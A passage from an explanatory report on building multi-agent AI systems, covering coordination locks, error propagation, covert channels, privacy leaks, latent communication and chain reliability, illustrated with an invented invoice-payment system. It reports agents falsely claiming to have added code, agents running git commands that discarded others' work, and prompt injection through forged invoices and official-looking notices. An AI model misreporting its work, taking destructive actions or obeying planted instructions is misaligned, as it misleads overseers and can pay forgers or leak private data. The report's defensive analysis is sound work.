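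Cursor also dropped two safeguards. One was an integrator agent that checked and combined all the work, which became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. The other was a rule that the program had to be free of errors before every commit, which meant a single typo could stop the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin found that without the rule the number of errors stayed small and steady, and suggests a separate clean-up pass before release. This approach is acceptable for a research browser that Cursor never meant outsiders to use, but not for a payment history, where an error could be a duplicate transfer.

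Carlini's team of 16 agents, which wrote a C compiler, used locks successfully. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to the shared repository. If two agents tried to claim the same task, git forced the second to choose another. Each agent then worked in its own copy of the repository, merged in the others' changes, uploaded the result and removed its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

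The contrast with Cursor probably has two causes. Cursor's agents all needed the same lock, while Carlini's each locked a separate task and could work for a long time before claiming another. Git also enforced the claims, so the system depended less on agents following the rules. Course slides from UT Austin generalise the design to any atomic way of claiming a task combined with any way of isolating files. In the slides, agents claim a task by creating a directory, which fails if the directory already exists.

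Carlini's locks stopped helping when the agents tried to compile Linux, which was effectively one huge task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled a random majority of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the agents' compiler. A failure pointed to a bug affecting those few files, so different agents found different bugs. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code.

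Separate copies take up space. When Jarred Sumner used Claude agents to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, into another programming language, the repository was too big to give every agent its own copy. In an account that Bun published in July 2026, Sumner describes starting with many agents in one working copy. About two minutes in, one agent ran a git command that sets aside all unsaved changes, including those of other agents, and another ran one that discards them. Sumner then banned every git command except those that commit a specific file, and divided 64 agents among four copies.

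The agents later had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix. Software ran the compiler's check once for each part of the program, saved the errors grouped by file, and divided them among the agents, who weren't allowed to rerun the check. In each group of four agents, one fixed errors, two reviewed the fixes, and one applied the corrections. The busiest hour produced 695 commits. A ban in the prompt was apparently enough to stop the trouble with git, but not to stop tests from using up memory and disk space, so Sumner had the operating system impose limits.

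These accounts are useful for the failures they describe, but they don't show which method is best. None of them is a controlled comparison, and Cursor changed its models and prompts along with its design. Carlini and Sumner both work for Anthropic, which makes the models they used.

### When two agents edit the same code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled test of agents working in separate copies that are later merged. Each of its 652 tasks gives two agents different features to add to the same program. The features are compatible, but usually require changes to the same code. The agents can message each other at any time. When both have finished, software merges their changes, using a small model to settle trivial differences such as indentation, and runs the tests for both features.

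Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that added both features. On 46 tasks from three of the easier sets, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. If each added agent brought another feature that had to pass, some of this drop would be expected. Two independent features that each pass 82.8 percent of the time both pass 68.6 percent of the time. At that rate, three features would all pass 57 percent of the time and four would all pass 47 percent of the time, which is still higher than the measured results.

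Messages between agents took up as much as 20 percent of their steps. They significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but didn't significantly raise success for any. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write code that didn't work together. In one case, they divided up the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use.

Pairs of agents that exchanged a plan in the first turn had merge conflicts in 29.4 percent of tasks, compared with 51.5 percent for other pairs. Agents also mentioned more line numbers and file names in runs without conflicts. These are correlations, but they held at nearly every level of difficulty.

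Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination broke down. In 42 percent, an agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if it hadn't. In another 32 percent, an agent broke a promise. For example, one agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner couldn't have known, because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code. In the remaining 26 percent, agents failed to communicate, for instance by not answering a direct question. The researchers suggest that agents should paste the exact definition of a function into a message, agree on where each piece of code goes, and test the combined code before declaring it finished.

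CooperBench is harder than most teamwork in a large project because its features were chosen to overlap, and its models date from 2025. Carlini's agents also merged one another's changes themselves and could test and repair the result, while no agent in CooperBench works on the merged program. Separate copies are much safer when the agent that merges them has the time and the tests to fix what breaks.

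### How a false statement gains authority

Locks and version checks don't test whether an entry is true. Suppose the invoice reader misreads a line and writes in the firm's shared notes that Halden Paper allows 60 days for payment, when it allows 30. The orchestrator plans around 60 days, and the payment agent gives "60-day terms" as its reason for waiting. An agent that reads the notes next month finds three entries that agree. All three come from one misreading, but the agent can't tell unless each entry names its source.

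In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how far such a statement can spread by putting an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's standing instructions in six popular frameworks for building agent teams. In five of the six, every agent ended up repeating or relying on the notice, even in teams with a reviewer. This was a severe test, because agents are supposed to trust their standing instructions. In two frameworks with a central agent, an error had an infection rate of 100 percent when it started with that agent, compared with 9.7 and 15.9 percent when it started with a worker.

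In a further experiment, the false claim arrived in an ordinary message. When stated plainly, it rarely reached the final result, though in one setting it did in 46.7 percent of runs. When the researchers presented the same kind of claim as company policy or an urgent security notice, it reached the final result in 77 to 100 percent of runs in five frameworks, and in 32 to 52 percent in the sixth. A claim's wording can therefore give it authority even before agents repeat it.

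*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) reports a similar build-up in a chain of four agents: a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. The share of contaminated outputs rose from 40 to 75 percent along the chain, so the validator at the end evidently didn't stop the spread.

Wang also tested how long different kinds of false content last in a conversation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, always rejected the claim that Lyon is the capital of France, but in all ten trials it still followed an invented preference, such as always recommending one programming language, after ten turns. Two other models accepted false facts as well as invented preferences. When a model does correct a false fact, it is probably because it learned the right answer in training. It won't have learned Halden Paper's payment terms that way, so agents have little protection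 against mistakes in a firm's own records.

The trace study by Mazhar and colleagues shows how hard such errors can be to notice. They ran 32 tasks with attached files, damaged what the agents extracted from those files, and compared each damaged run with a clean one, for 614 pairs in total.

| What the damage did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Changed the answer but not the sequence of steps | 15.3% |
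| Changed the steps but not the answer | 40.3% |
| Changed both | 39.9% |
| Changed neither | 4.5% |

In one run of the first kind, a watermark on an image made the agents omit some fractions from a list, although they called the same tools in the same order as before. Runs of this kind also used about as many tokens as clean ones, so a monitor that looks for errors, retries or high token use would not have flagged them.

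### Tracking where a claim came from

Xie and colleagues propose software that sits between the agents and records where each claim came from. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. A claim that follows from the confirmed ones goes through. If a claim contradicts them, the software returns the message, with the evidence, to the agent that wrote it for correction. The remaining claims are uncertain, and the designer chooses whether to verify them or pass them on with a warning label. An unverified claim doesn't join the confirmed ones, however many agents repeat it.

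The table gives averages over three frameworks and three ways of wording the false claim.

| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Usable and free of it | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Tracking, with uncertain claims labelled | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Tracking, with uncertain claims from central agents verified | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
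| Tracking, with all uncertain claims verified | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Verifying everything used nearly three times as many tokens as labelling and gained five points, so most of the benefit comes from the tracking itself. Some results were below the average. With labels alone, only 58.3 percent of runs in the LangGraph framework stayed free of a false claim worded as company policy. The software also has to be able to block messages. When Xie and colleagues removed that ability but kept the detection, 3.1 percent of results were free of the claim, compared with 2.2 percent with no defence.

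The verification relied on a collection of facts that the researchers had built themselves, and a firm would have to maintain its own. Wang's most effective remedy, checks at every handoff, blocked all the contamination in the four-agent chain, but it compared each output with a clean one produced before the contamination. This requirement is stricter because new work has no clean output to compare against.

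Wang therefore also tried a check without reference outputs, in which a separate call to the same model reviewed the output without seeing the contaminated context. This reduced contamination by 20 to 79 percent across eight models, with a median of 36.5 percent. Asking a model to review its work inside the contaminated context was unreliable, and the effects ranged from a 45 percent reduction to a 14 percent increase. These results support Yan's advice to give reviewers a clean context, though Wang mostly tested older models.

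Mazhar and colleagues propose simple checks at the points where agents exchange information, such as whether a table's headings line up with its columns and whether any division's growth exceeds the whole company's revenue. They didn't test these checks. The checks would catch implausible values but not a plausible wrong one such as 60 days. To help agents catch that kind of error, each entry in the shared notes should give its author, its date and the document it came from. An agent could then see that all three entries on Halden Paper come from one invoice, and read the invoice.

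### When exchange corrects errors

Agents that share their reasoning can correct mistakes as well as spread them. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, had two small models answer multiple-choice questions separately. Each then read the other's reasoning and could change its answer. On 58 cybersecurity questions, Phi-3 corrected 20 wrong answers and changed only one right answer to a wrong one, which raised its score from 60.3 to 93.1 percent. Gemma-2's score rose from 87.9 to 93.1 percent. Phi-3 finished above Gemma-2's original score, so it must have done more than copy Gemma-2's answers.

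Exchange helped less when there were fewer errors to correct. On networking questions, Phi-3's accuracy rose from 83.7 to 91.8 percent, but Gemma-2's fell from 90.8 to 89.8 percent, a net loss of one question. The models are small and old, and multiple-choice questions make it easy to recognise a better answer.

In this experiment, each model committed to an answer before seeing the other's, and the two exchanged reasons as well as conclusions. An agent that starts by reading the shared notes has neither advantage. When a fact matters, a second agent, ideally on a different model, should work it out from the source before looking at the existing entry. If the two agree, the firm has two separate readings of the document.

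### Hostile instructions in shared records

An attacker can deliberately use shared records to spread instructions or false claims. Agents read web pages, emails and invoices written by outsiders, and these may contain text addressed to the agent. If an agent copies that text into a shared record, other agents receive it from a fellow agent rather than an outsider. The text can also remain in the record after the run ends. In Wang's tests, planted instructions persisted whenever a model adopted them. Xie and colleagues found that false claims spread best when they looked like official orders.

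The main defence is to separate data from instructions. Agents should receive outside text, and anything another agent derives from it, as material to examine, labelled with its origin. Instructions should come only from sources that outside text can't alter, such as the user's request, the contract and a part of the store that only authorised people can change. The software has to assign the labels according to who wrote the entry, because an attacker can write "verified by the administrator" in the text.

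*Signed but Not Safe* is only weak evidence for this, since its false "revision" did little harm even with ordinary structured messages. Labels can also fail because a model receives data and instructions as text in the same context and may follow the data as if it were instructions. The system is safer if the agent that reads outside documents returns only a few typed fields and has no tools for consequential actions.

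A firm can impose these rules on its own agents but not on a supplier's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) bases its framework for the Australian government on this distinction. In that framework, the available controls depend on whether one organisation governs every agent, several share agreed rules, or nobody is in charge. A firm should therefore treat messages from a supplier's agent as outside text, even when they arrive through a standard protocol.

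Permission to write to a record can matter more than permission to read it. The payment agent's contract lets it take account numbers only from the firm's supplier records, which works as long as outsiders can't influence those records. If the invoice reader is allowed to update them, it can copy a new account number from a forged invoice into the supplier's record, and the payment agent will then pay the forger while following its contract. The invoice reader should only be able to propose the change, and a person should confirm it with the supplier using contact details the firm already had.

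## Finding and closing hidden channels

Permissions protect the records that designers know their agents share. Agents can also affect each other through hidden channels, which are undeclared routes such as a temporary folder or a login that nobody thought of as shared. The firm's payment history isn't a hidden channel, because the payment agent's contract names it. Most hidden channels are accidental. For example, if the invoice reader leaves a draft in a folder that the payment agent can search, the payment agent may take the wrong amount from it, even though every message between the two was correct.

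### The confinement problem

The problem is older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure it can't pass the data to the program's owner. A leak is harder to notice than a wrong answer because it usually leaves the customer no evidence.

Lampson sorted the possible routes into three kinds. Storage includes any file the program can write and its owner can later read. Legitimate channels have a proper use but can carry more than they should, like the bill the owner has to receive. Covert channels were never meant to carry information, like the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

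Total isolation would stop every leak, but Lampson considered it impractical, and it would make agents useless. His more workable rule lets a confined program call another program only if the customer trusts that program or confines it too. The same rule applies to the tools an agent calls.

The designer then has to list and block every channel. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking a channel is impractical, the designer can limit how much information it carries. A free-text `reason` field in the payment agent's reply has room for an account number. If the agent has to choose one of eight standard reasons instead, the field carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per message.

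### Defining the absence of influence

A list of routes can always miss one. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, avoided this by defining security in terms of effects. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Let w be the sequence of all commands that users give the system, and let w₋A be the same sequence with A's commands taken out. Then A doesn't interfere with B if, for every w,

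what B sees after w = what B sees after w₋A.

For example, suppose a file doesn't exist at the start, and A's commands to create, change or delete it don't interfere with B. Then whenever B looks for the file, the system reports that it doesn't exist, whatever A has done.

Agents that work together have to influence each other, so full noninterference is too strict. The invoice reader should affect the payment agent, but only through the orchestrator's request. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, calls this kind of policy channel control. Rushby's example is an encryption device in which message bodies may cross from one side to the other only through the encryption unit, and address headers only through a bypass. A definition of channel control has to consider what happens between cause and effect. The reader's action may change what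 the payment agent sees only if the orchestrator acts in between. Such a definition is easy to get wrong, and Rushby says that Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt was incorrect, as they later recognised.

These definitions assume a machine that always gives the same output for the same input. Agents don't, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. *AgentSecBench* (2026) adapts noninterference in this way, with random outputs and an explicit allowance for permitted flows. For two agents, let m be the declared messages that B receives, and let x and x′ be two versions of something private to A. If there is no hidden channel, then

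P(B's output | m, x) = P(B's output | m, x′).

### Auditing what agents can touch

An audit should start from the agents' actual permissions, because design documents list only the routes that somebody thought of. For each agent, the auditor lists everything it can change (W) and everything whose condition it can notice (R), including through its tools. "Change" covers deleting a thing, locking it or using it up, and "notice" covers getting an error or having to wait. If D(A, B) is the set of declared routes from A to B, the routes that need attention are

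H(A, B) = (W(A) ∩ R(B)) − D(A, B).

With three agents, there are six such lists, one for each direction between each pair. Any program that copies data from one place to another should count as an agent too, or the auditor will miss routes that pass through it. The auditor can check the lists against traces. If a trace shows an agent using a file or service that isn't on its list, the auditor has overlooked a permission.

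*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) lists seven places to look: final outputs, messages between agents, the data agents send to tools, the results tools return, shared memory, logs, and saved files. Lampson's examples add locks and system load.

The auditor then removes, restricts or declares each extra route. Here are some invented cases from the invoice system.

| What the agents share | What goes wrong | Remedy |
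|---|---|---|
| Leftover files | The invoice reader leaves a draft with the amount before tax, and the payment agent's file search finds it | Remove: a separate folder for each agent, which the software deletes after the run |
| A tool's side effect | Opening an invoice marks it "processed" in the accounts program, and the payment agent takes this to mean "paid" | Remove: a read-only tool for the invoice reader |
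| Cached results | The payment agent looks up a supplier's account and gets an old answer that the software had stored for another agent | Restrict: a separate cache for each agent, with a short time limit |
| One login for several agents | Another agent uses up the bank's limit on requests, so the payment agent can't find out whether its order went through | Restrict: separate logins and limits |
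| A free-text field | The payment agent explains a rejected transfer and includes the account number | Restrict: a fixed list of reasons |
| Logs | The orchestrator can search logs that contain the payment agent's tool calls | Restrict: access for engineers and auditors only |
| A "disputed" flag in the accounts program | Nothing yet: the orchestrator sets the flag and the payment agent sensibly waits, but no contract mentions it | Declare: both contracts state what the flag means and who may set it |

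Agents with separate folders, caches and logins repeat each other's lookups, and the firm has more accounts to manage. When agents need a route between them, declaring it is better than separating them, because someone then becomes responsible for checking what passes through it.

The audit also goes out of date whenever the system grows. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) points out that sensitive data can reach each added agent even without an attack or malicious instruction. Two agents may share a value only with each other until a third joins and one of them forwards the value to it.

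### Testing for influence

A test can reveal a channel that the audit missed. Suppose the invoice reader keeps private notes on suppliers, and a tester wants to know whether these affect the payment agent by an undeclared route. The tester writes two versions of the notes, one in which Halden Paper is a reliable supplier and one in which it has sent wrong invoices before.

In each run, the reader works with one version of the notes on a copy of the system with a simulated bank. The reader's changes to files, caches and accounts take effect as usual, but the tester discards the reader's messages and gives the payment agent the same recorded request every time. The declared messages are therefore identical in all the runs, but any undeclared influence still reaches the payment agent.

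The request should be borderline, such as an invoice with an unclear delivery record, so that the payment agent sometimes pays and sometimes asks a question. If the agent always paid, a weak influence might make no visible difference. The tester also resets the shared resources before each run and runs the two versions in random order, so that a change in the model halfway through can't produce a false difference.

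After 200 runs with each version, the payment agent has asked a question in 52 percent of runs with the favourable notes and 71 percent with the unfavourable ones. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 200 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 200) ≈ 0.048.

The gap of 0.19 is about four standard errors. If the notes had no influence, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 10,000 tests. To find the route, the tester can isolate the suspected resources one at a time and repeat the test. If the gap disappears when the agents have separate caches, the influence came through the cache. If there are two routes, closing one may only narrow the gap.

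Now suppose the figures are 52 and 53 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +11 points, so the notes could still have a sizeable effect. A test of this size would miss a true gap of 5 points about five times in six. Narrowing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 4,800 runs with each version.

Even then, the result would apply only to the notes, request and decision the tester chose. The notes might affect a different decision, or make the agent more cautious about some invoices and less cautious about others, leaving the average unchanged. The copy of the system might also lack a shared cache that the live one has.

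This test can't detect a declared field that carries private information it shouldn't, because it keeps the messages fixed. To detect this, the tester changes the private fact and examines the messages. If the supplier's account number changes and the text in the `reason` field changes with it, the field is carrying information about the account number.

### Private data in ordinary messages

El Yagoubi and colleagues measured how often agents pass on more information than a task needs. Their benchmark has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and company administration. The typical scenario contains 29 sensitive fields, but the task requires only three. For example, an agent that schedules an appointment needs the patient's name but not the diagnosis. The researchers tested five models on the scenarios, both as a single agent and as a coordinator with one worker.

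| Where unnecessary sensitive data appeared | Share of 4,979 runs |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Memory shared by the two agents | 46.7% |
| Any of these three places, two agents | 68.9% |

In 41.7 percent of all two-agent runs, the messages or memory contained a leak but the final output did not. These made up about 60 percent of the runs with any leak, so a reviewer who read only final outputs would have missed most of the runs that leaked. A "leak" here means that an agent shared something the task didn't require, often with another agent in the same system, whether or not an outsider obtained it.

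Leaks in messages varied widely by model, occurring in 28.1 percent of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2 percent with Mistral Large. The models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better. *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, also cautions that a failure seen in a benchmark isn't necessarily common in real use.

Common safeguards reduced leaks in the final output much more than internal leaks. In a separate set of scenarios, a filter on the final output cut its leak rate from 48 to 1 percent but left the internal rate at 31 percent. A privacy instruction in the prompt cut the final output rate from 48 to 19 percent, but the internal rate only from 31 to 29 percent. Searching for known numbers or phrases wouldn't be enough either, since 82 percent of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues detected were paraphrases or similar disclosures that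 only a language model judge caught.

A filter on messages and memory worked much better. It removed every sensitive field that wasn't on the list of permitted fields for that route, and in 120 scenarios it reduced internal leaks from 31.5 to 2.4 percent. Task success fell from 78.6 to 73.9 percent, mostly where the agents had a legitimate need to share. The benchmark supplied the lists, but a firm would have to write its own. Without the filter, these scenarios leaked less than half as often as the main ones, so the filter might do less well on the main ones.

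### Keeping dangerous combinations apart

Designers who can control the routes between agents can also use those routes to prevent harm. Drexler argued for bounded components on the grounds that narrow roles are easier to make safe. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) adds an argument about combinations of capabilities.

Some harms require several capabilities at once. The main example combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to communicate with outsiders. If one agent has all three, an instruction hidden in a web page or invoice could make it send private data to an attacker. When the capabilities are divided so that no agent has all three, the same harm requires at least two agents and a message between them. Software can log, filter or block that message, so the system's safety no longer depends entirely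 on one model's judgment.

The invoice system roughly separates these capabilities. The invoice reader sees text from outsiders, the payment agent sees the bank details, and the orchestrator writes to suppliers. Suppose a forged invoice contains an instruction to email the firm's account records to the sender. For the attack to work, the instruction has to get through the reader's few output fields, and the account numbers have to get out of the payment agent, whose contract forbids including them in its replies.

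This protection disappears if the software attaches the payment agent's full transcript to its reply. The orchestrator can then see the account numbers and send email, and if it also opens the invoice, it has all three capabilities. The argument therefore depends on there being no hidden channels, which an audit is meant to establish.

Hyland and colleagues acknowledge several limits. An agent can put forbidden information into a permitted message. In AgentLeak, agents often did this without being attacked. Agents can also combine their capabilities by delegating to one another, so the designer has to examine the whole network of agents and not just each one's permissions. An orchestrator with access to everything would recreate the single powerful agent that the design was meant to avoid.

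A further limit is logical. If P₁, …, Pₙ are the guarantees that each agent satisfies and G is the property the whole system needs, then in general

P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ⇏ G.

For example, two payment agents might each be forbidden to transfer more than 10,000 euros without approval. If each pays 6,200 euros towards the same invoice, neither breaks the rule, but the firm has paid 12,400 euros without approval. Hyland and colleagues want theorems that specify when local guarantees imply a global one. Without such theorems, they write, modularity is "an engineering heuristic rather than a safety guarantee".

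Some work is also hard to divide. An assistant that answers strangers' questions about a customer's order needs private data, untrusted text and outside communication. Splitting that work among agents still adds places to check messages, but legitimate and harmful messages must cross the same boundaries. The paper, a position paper, doesn't test whether checks at those boundaries can distinguish legitimate messages from harmful ones.

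### Passing internal states instead of text

The checks described so far work because people and code can read what agents send. Some researchers are replacing this text with numbers that models compute internally. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen methods of this kind. Many pass on the KV cache, the intermediate results that a model stores for each token so that it doesn't have to process the text again. The receiving model can then continue almost as if it had read the sender's context itself.

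This saves time because the sender doesn't write a message token by token and the receiver doesn't have to process one. It may also preserve information that a short message leaves out, such as how likely the sender considered other answers. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) reports accuracy about 3.1 to 5.4 percent higher than with text, at 2.5 times the speed. In early experiments, *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) passed information between models with different contexts 8.5 times faster than text did. Liu warns against ranking methods by such figures, since the models, hardware and baselines differ.

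Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the receiver used what the sender knew. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the receiver the wrong cache. One model scored 100 percent with the right cache on questions that required facts only the sender had seen. With a cache that lacked those facts, it scored 23 to 25 percent, about the same as guessing among four options.

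On standard mathematics and science questions, which the receiver could solve alone, replacing the right question's cache with another question's made almost no difference to accuracy. Cheng and colleagues ran 500 questions under five random seeds and showed that the two accuracies were within 2.8 points of each other for three sizes of the Qwen3 model. They chose that margin in advance because it was the gain originally reported for the system. The preset margin makes this null result much more informative than two similar accuracies alone, such as 52 and 53 percent. On medical questions, blanking the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while using another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4, so nearly all the benefit there came from having some well-formed cache, regardless of which question it came from.

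Cheng and colleagues also detected no transfer of specific content with the released version of Cache-to-Cache. The design may explain this, since Rossi and colleagues note that the method requires both models to have the same context.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found more benefit from message content. On a set of hard mathematics problems, messages raised a small Qwen3 model's score by 15.00 points. Of this gain, 8.33 points remained when the message came from a different problem, and the other 6.67 depended on receiving the right message. On easier problems, messages lowered the score by 1.00 point overall, the sum of a 6.17-point loss from receiving any message and a 5.17-point gain from its content. The result on easier problems is hard to reconcile with the 2.8-point limit, but it comes from 100 problems, so the larger study is probably the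 better guide.

Caches are much harder to inspect than text because they have no fields for a schema check to examine and no words for a reviewer or filter to read. Liu accepts that this makes debugging, auditing and safety review harder. The experiment with private facts also suggests a privacy problem. If a cache can carry everything the receiver needs from the sender's context, the payment agent's cache could carry account numbers to any agent that receives it. An interface can declare the cache as an input, but the declaration no longer limits what information passes between agents.

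*KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark to protect a cache's integrity as it passes between agents. Like a signature on a list of requirements, the watermark can show whether someone altered the contents, but not whether the contents were correct or permitted. Passing caches also requires the agents to use compatible models unless someone trains a translator between them, so it is harder to replace one agent at a time.

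Liu recommends that closely linked agents exchange internal states when speed matters and nobody needs to read the messages, and that agents use text when people have to oversee the work or different organisations are involved. The agents in the invoice system should keep using text, because code has to compare the amount with the approval limit and a manager may later ask why a payment went out.

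## Estimating how reliable the combined system is

A firm that has tested each agent and each handoff separately still needs to know how often the whole system gets a payment right. Hyland and colleagues point out that guarantees for each agent don't in general combine into a guarantee for the system. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) sets out conditions under which they do, and tests the one that designers most often take for granted.

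### When two contracts fit together

Suppose one agent hands work to another, and the handoff has its own guarantee, such as delivering the message unaltered. The contracts are compatible if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What it requires | How the invoice system could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible types | The second agent accepts every type of output the first may produce | The orchestrator sends the amount as text, and the payment agent expects a whole number |
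| Guarantee meets assumption | The first agent's guarantee, together with the handoff's, implies everything the second assumes | The orchestrator guarantees that a manager approved the supplier, and the payment agent assumes approval of this invoice |
| Consistent permissions | Nothing the first agent may do is forbidden to the second | The orchestrator may write to suppliers, and the payment agent may not |
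| Safe recovery | After the first agent repairs a fault, its output still meets the second's assumptions | The orchestrator corrects a wrong amount, which then no longer matches the approval |

If these conditions hold, and the two agents and the handoff all satisfy their contracts, the combination satisfies its contract too. But the condition on permissions, like Song's rule on delegated authority, would forbid the invoice system if taken literally. It makes more sense as a ban on handing over work that the receiver isn't allowed to do.

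Multiplying success rates requires a fifth condition, conditional independence. Let A and B be the events that the first and second agents satisfy their contracts, and H the event that the handoff is in order. The condition is

P(B | A and H) = P(B | H).

In other words, once the handoff is in order, knowing that the first agent succeeded must not change the estimated probability that the second will. A blurred scan would break this condition, because the payment agent checks the same invoice as the invoice reader, and both are more likely to misread it. The researchers' software library, AgentAssert, multiplies the success rates but doesn't check any of the five conditions, so the builder has to check them.

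### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose the invoice reader, the orchestrator and the payment agent each succeed 95 percent of the time, and each of the two handoffs between them is in order 98 percent of the time. With independence, the whole chain succeeds with probability

0.95³ × 0.98² ≈ 0.823.

Without independence, the worst case is that no two failures ever fall on the same invoice. The agents then spoil 5 percent of invoices each and the handoffs 2 percent each, which makes 19 percent, so at least 81 percent of payments go right. For n parts with success rates p₁, …, pₙ, this floor is

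max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)).

In the best case, all the failures fall on the same invoices, and the chain succeeds as often as its weakest part, 95 percent of the time.

For this chain, the floor is so close to the product that the firm could drop the assumption of independence and use the floor with little change to its estimate. If four stages each succeed 75 percent of the time, however, the product is about 0.316 and the floor is 0, because each stage could fail on a different quarter of the jobs. The ceiling is 0.75, so testing the stages separately can't distinguish a system that never works from one that works three times out of four.

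A tester can avoid the independence assumption by measuring each step only on jobs where every earlier step succeeded. The product of those rates is the exact success rate of the whole sequence. *Raven* (2026) bases its composition theorem on this idea, defining each step's reliability conditional on the history before it. The tester then has to run the steps in order, which loses some of the benefit the component school hoped to get from testing agents separately.

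Long chains also need a way to recover from failures. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole run succeeds 37 percent of the time. If the system notices and repairs 95 percent of failures, at most 5 percent of runs (100 × 0.01 × 0.05) contain an unrepaired failure.

### Why shared failures help a chain and harm a check

Dependence between agents is harmful or helpful depending on what the agents are for. For two agents with success rates p₁ and p₂,

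P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + C

P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + C,

where C is the covariance, which is positive when the agents tend to fail on the same jobs. A chain needs both agents to succeed, so a positive C helps it: two failures on one job spoil only that job. A second reviewer is useful only on jobs where the first one fails, so the same C works against redundancy.

If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 1 percent of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.9, the covariance C is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081, and both miss 9.1 percent. In that case, the second reviewer catches only about one in eleven of the errors that the first misses. If the same pair were instead two stages of a chain that both had to succeed, this correlation would raise the chain's success rate from 81 to 89.1 percent.

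### Two copies of one model

To measure this dependence, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 short retail and banking missions, such as applying a refund policy, adding up an order or screening a name against a watchlist. One agent handed its work to a second, and ordinary code scored the work of both. The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B, a mid-sized open model. The second used the same model, a smaller model from the same company, or a model from Google, for 6,000 missions each.

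| Second agent's model | Both failed | Only the first failed | Only the second failed | Failed together, where either failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same company) | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (another company) | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 79.4% | 107 |

The odds ratio divides the second agent's odds of failing when the first has failed by its odds of failing when the first has succeeded, so a value of 1 would mean no association. It is a fairer measure here than the percentage in the fifth column. Ministral 8B is weaker than the other models and often failed alone, which lowers that percentage without weakening the association between its failures and its partner's.

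Changing the model therefore greatly reduced the association, though it remained very strong. Changing the company as well brought no clear further reduction, since chance could easily explain the gap between 131 and 107. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted a further reduction before they ran the test, and they report that the prediction failed. They tried only one substitute from each company, so the result is a weak guide to buying models in general.

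The 6,000 missions with two copies of one model also illustrate both formulas. If the two agents' results were independent, their separate success rates would imply that both succeed on 38.1 percent of missions and both fail on 14.6 percent. The actual figures were 59.7 and 36.3 percent. Multiplying the rates therefore greatly underestimated the reliability of the chain, and would have greatly overestimated the reliability of a pair of reviewers.

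Since the second agent worked from the first one's output, a single error could have caused both failures. But an error passed along the chain can't explain the shared failures in another layout, where three agents worked on the same mission and never saw each other's results. In that layout, two copies of one model still failed together on 83 to 85 percent of the missions where either failed.

Some jobs may be hard for every model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested several copies of one model on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and found that shared difficulty explained most of the association between their errors. Difficulty and accuracy alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. The copies also shared habits. When a teammate had received no hint, most of them gave the answer that came first in the list. Using a different model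 may avoid the shared habit, but that model will probably struggle with the hard jobs too.

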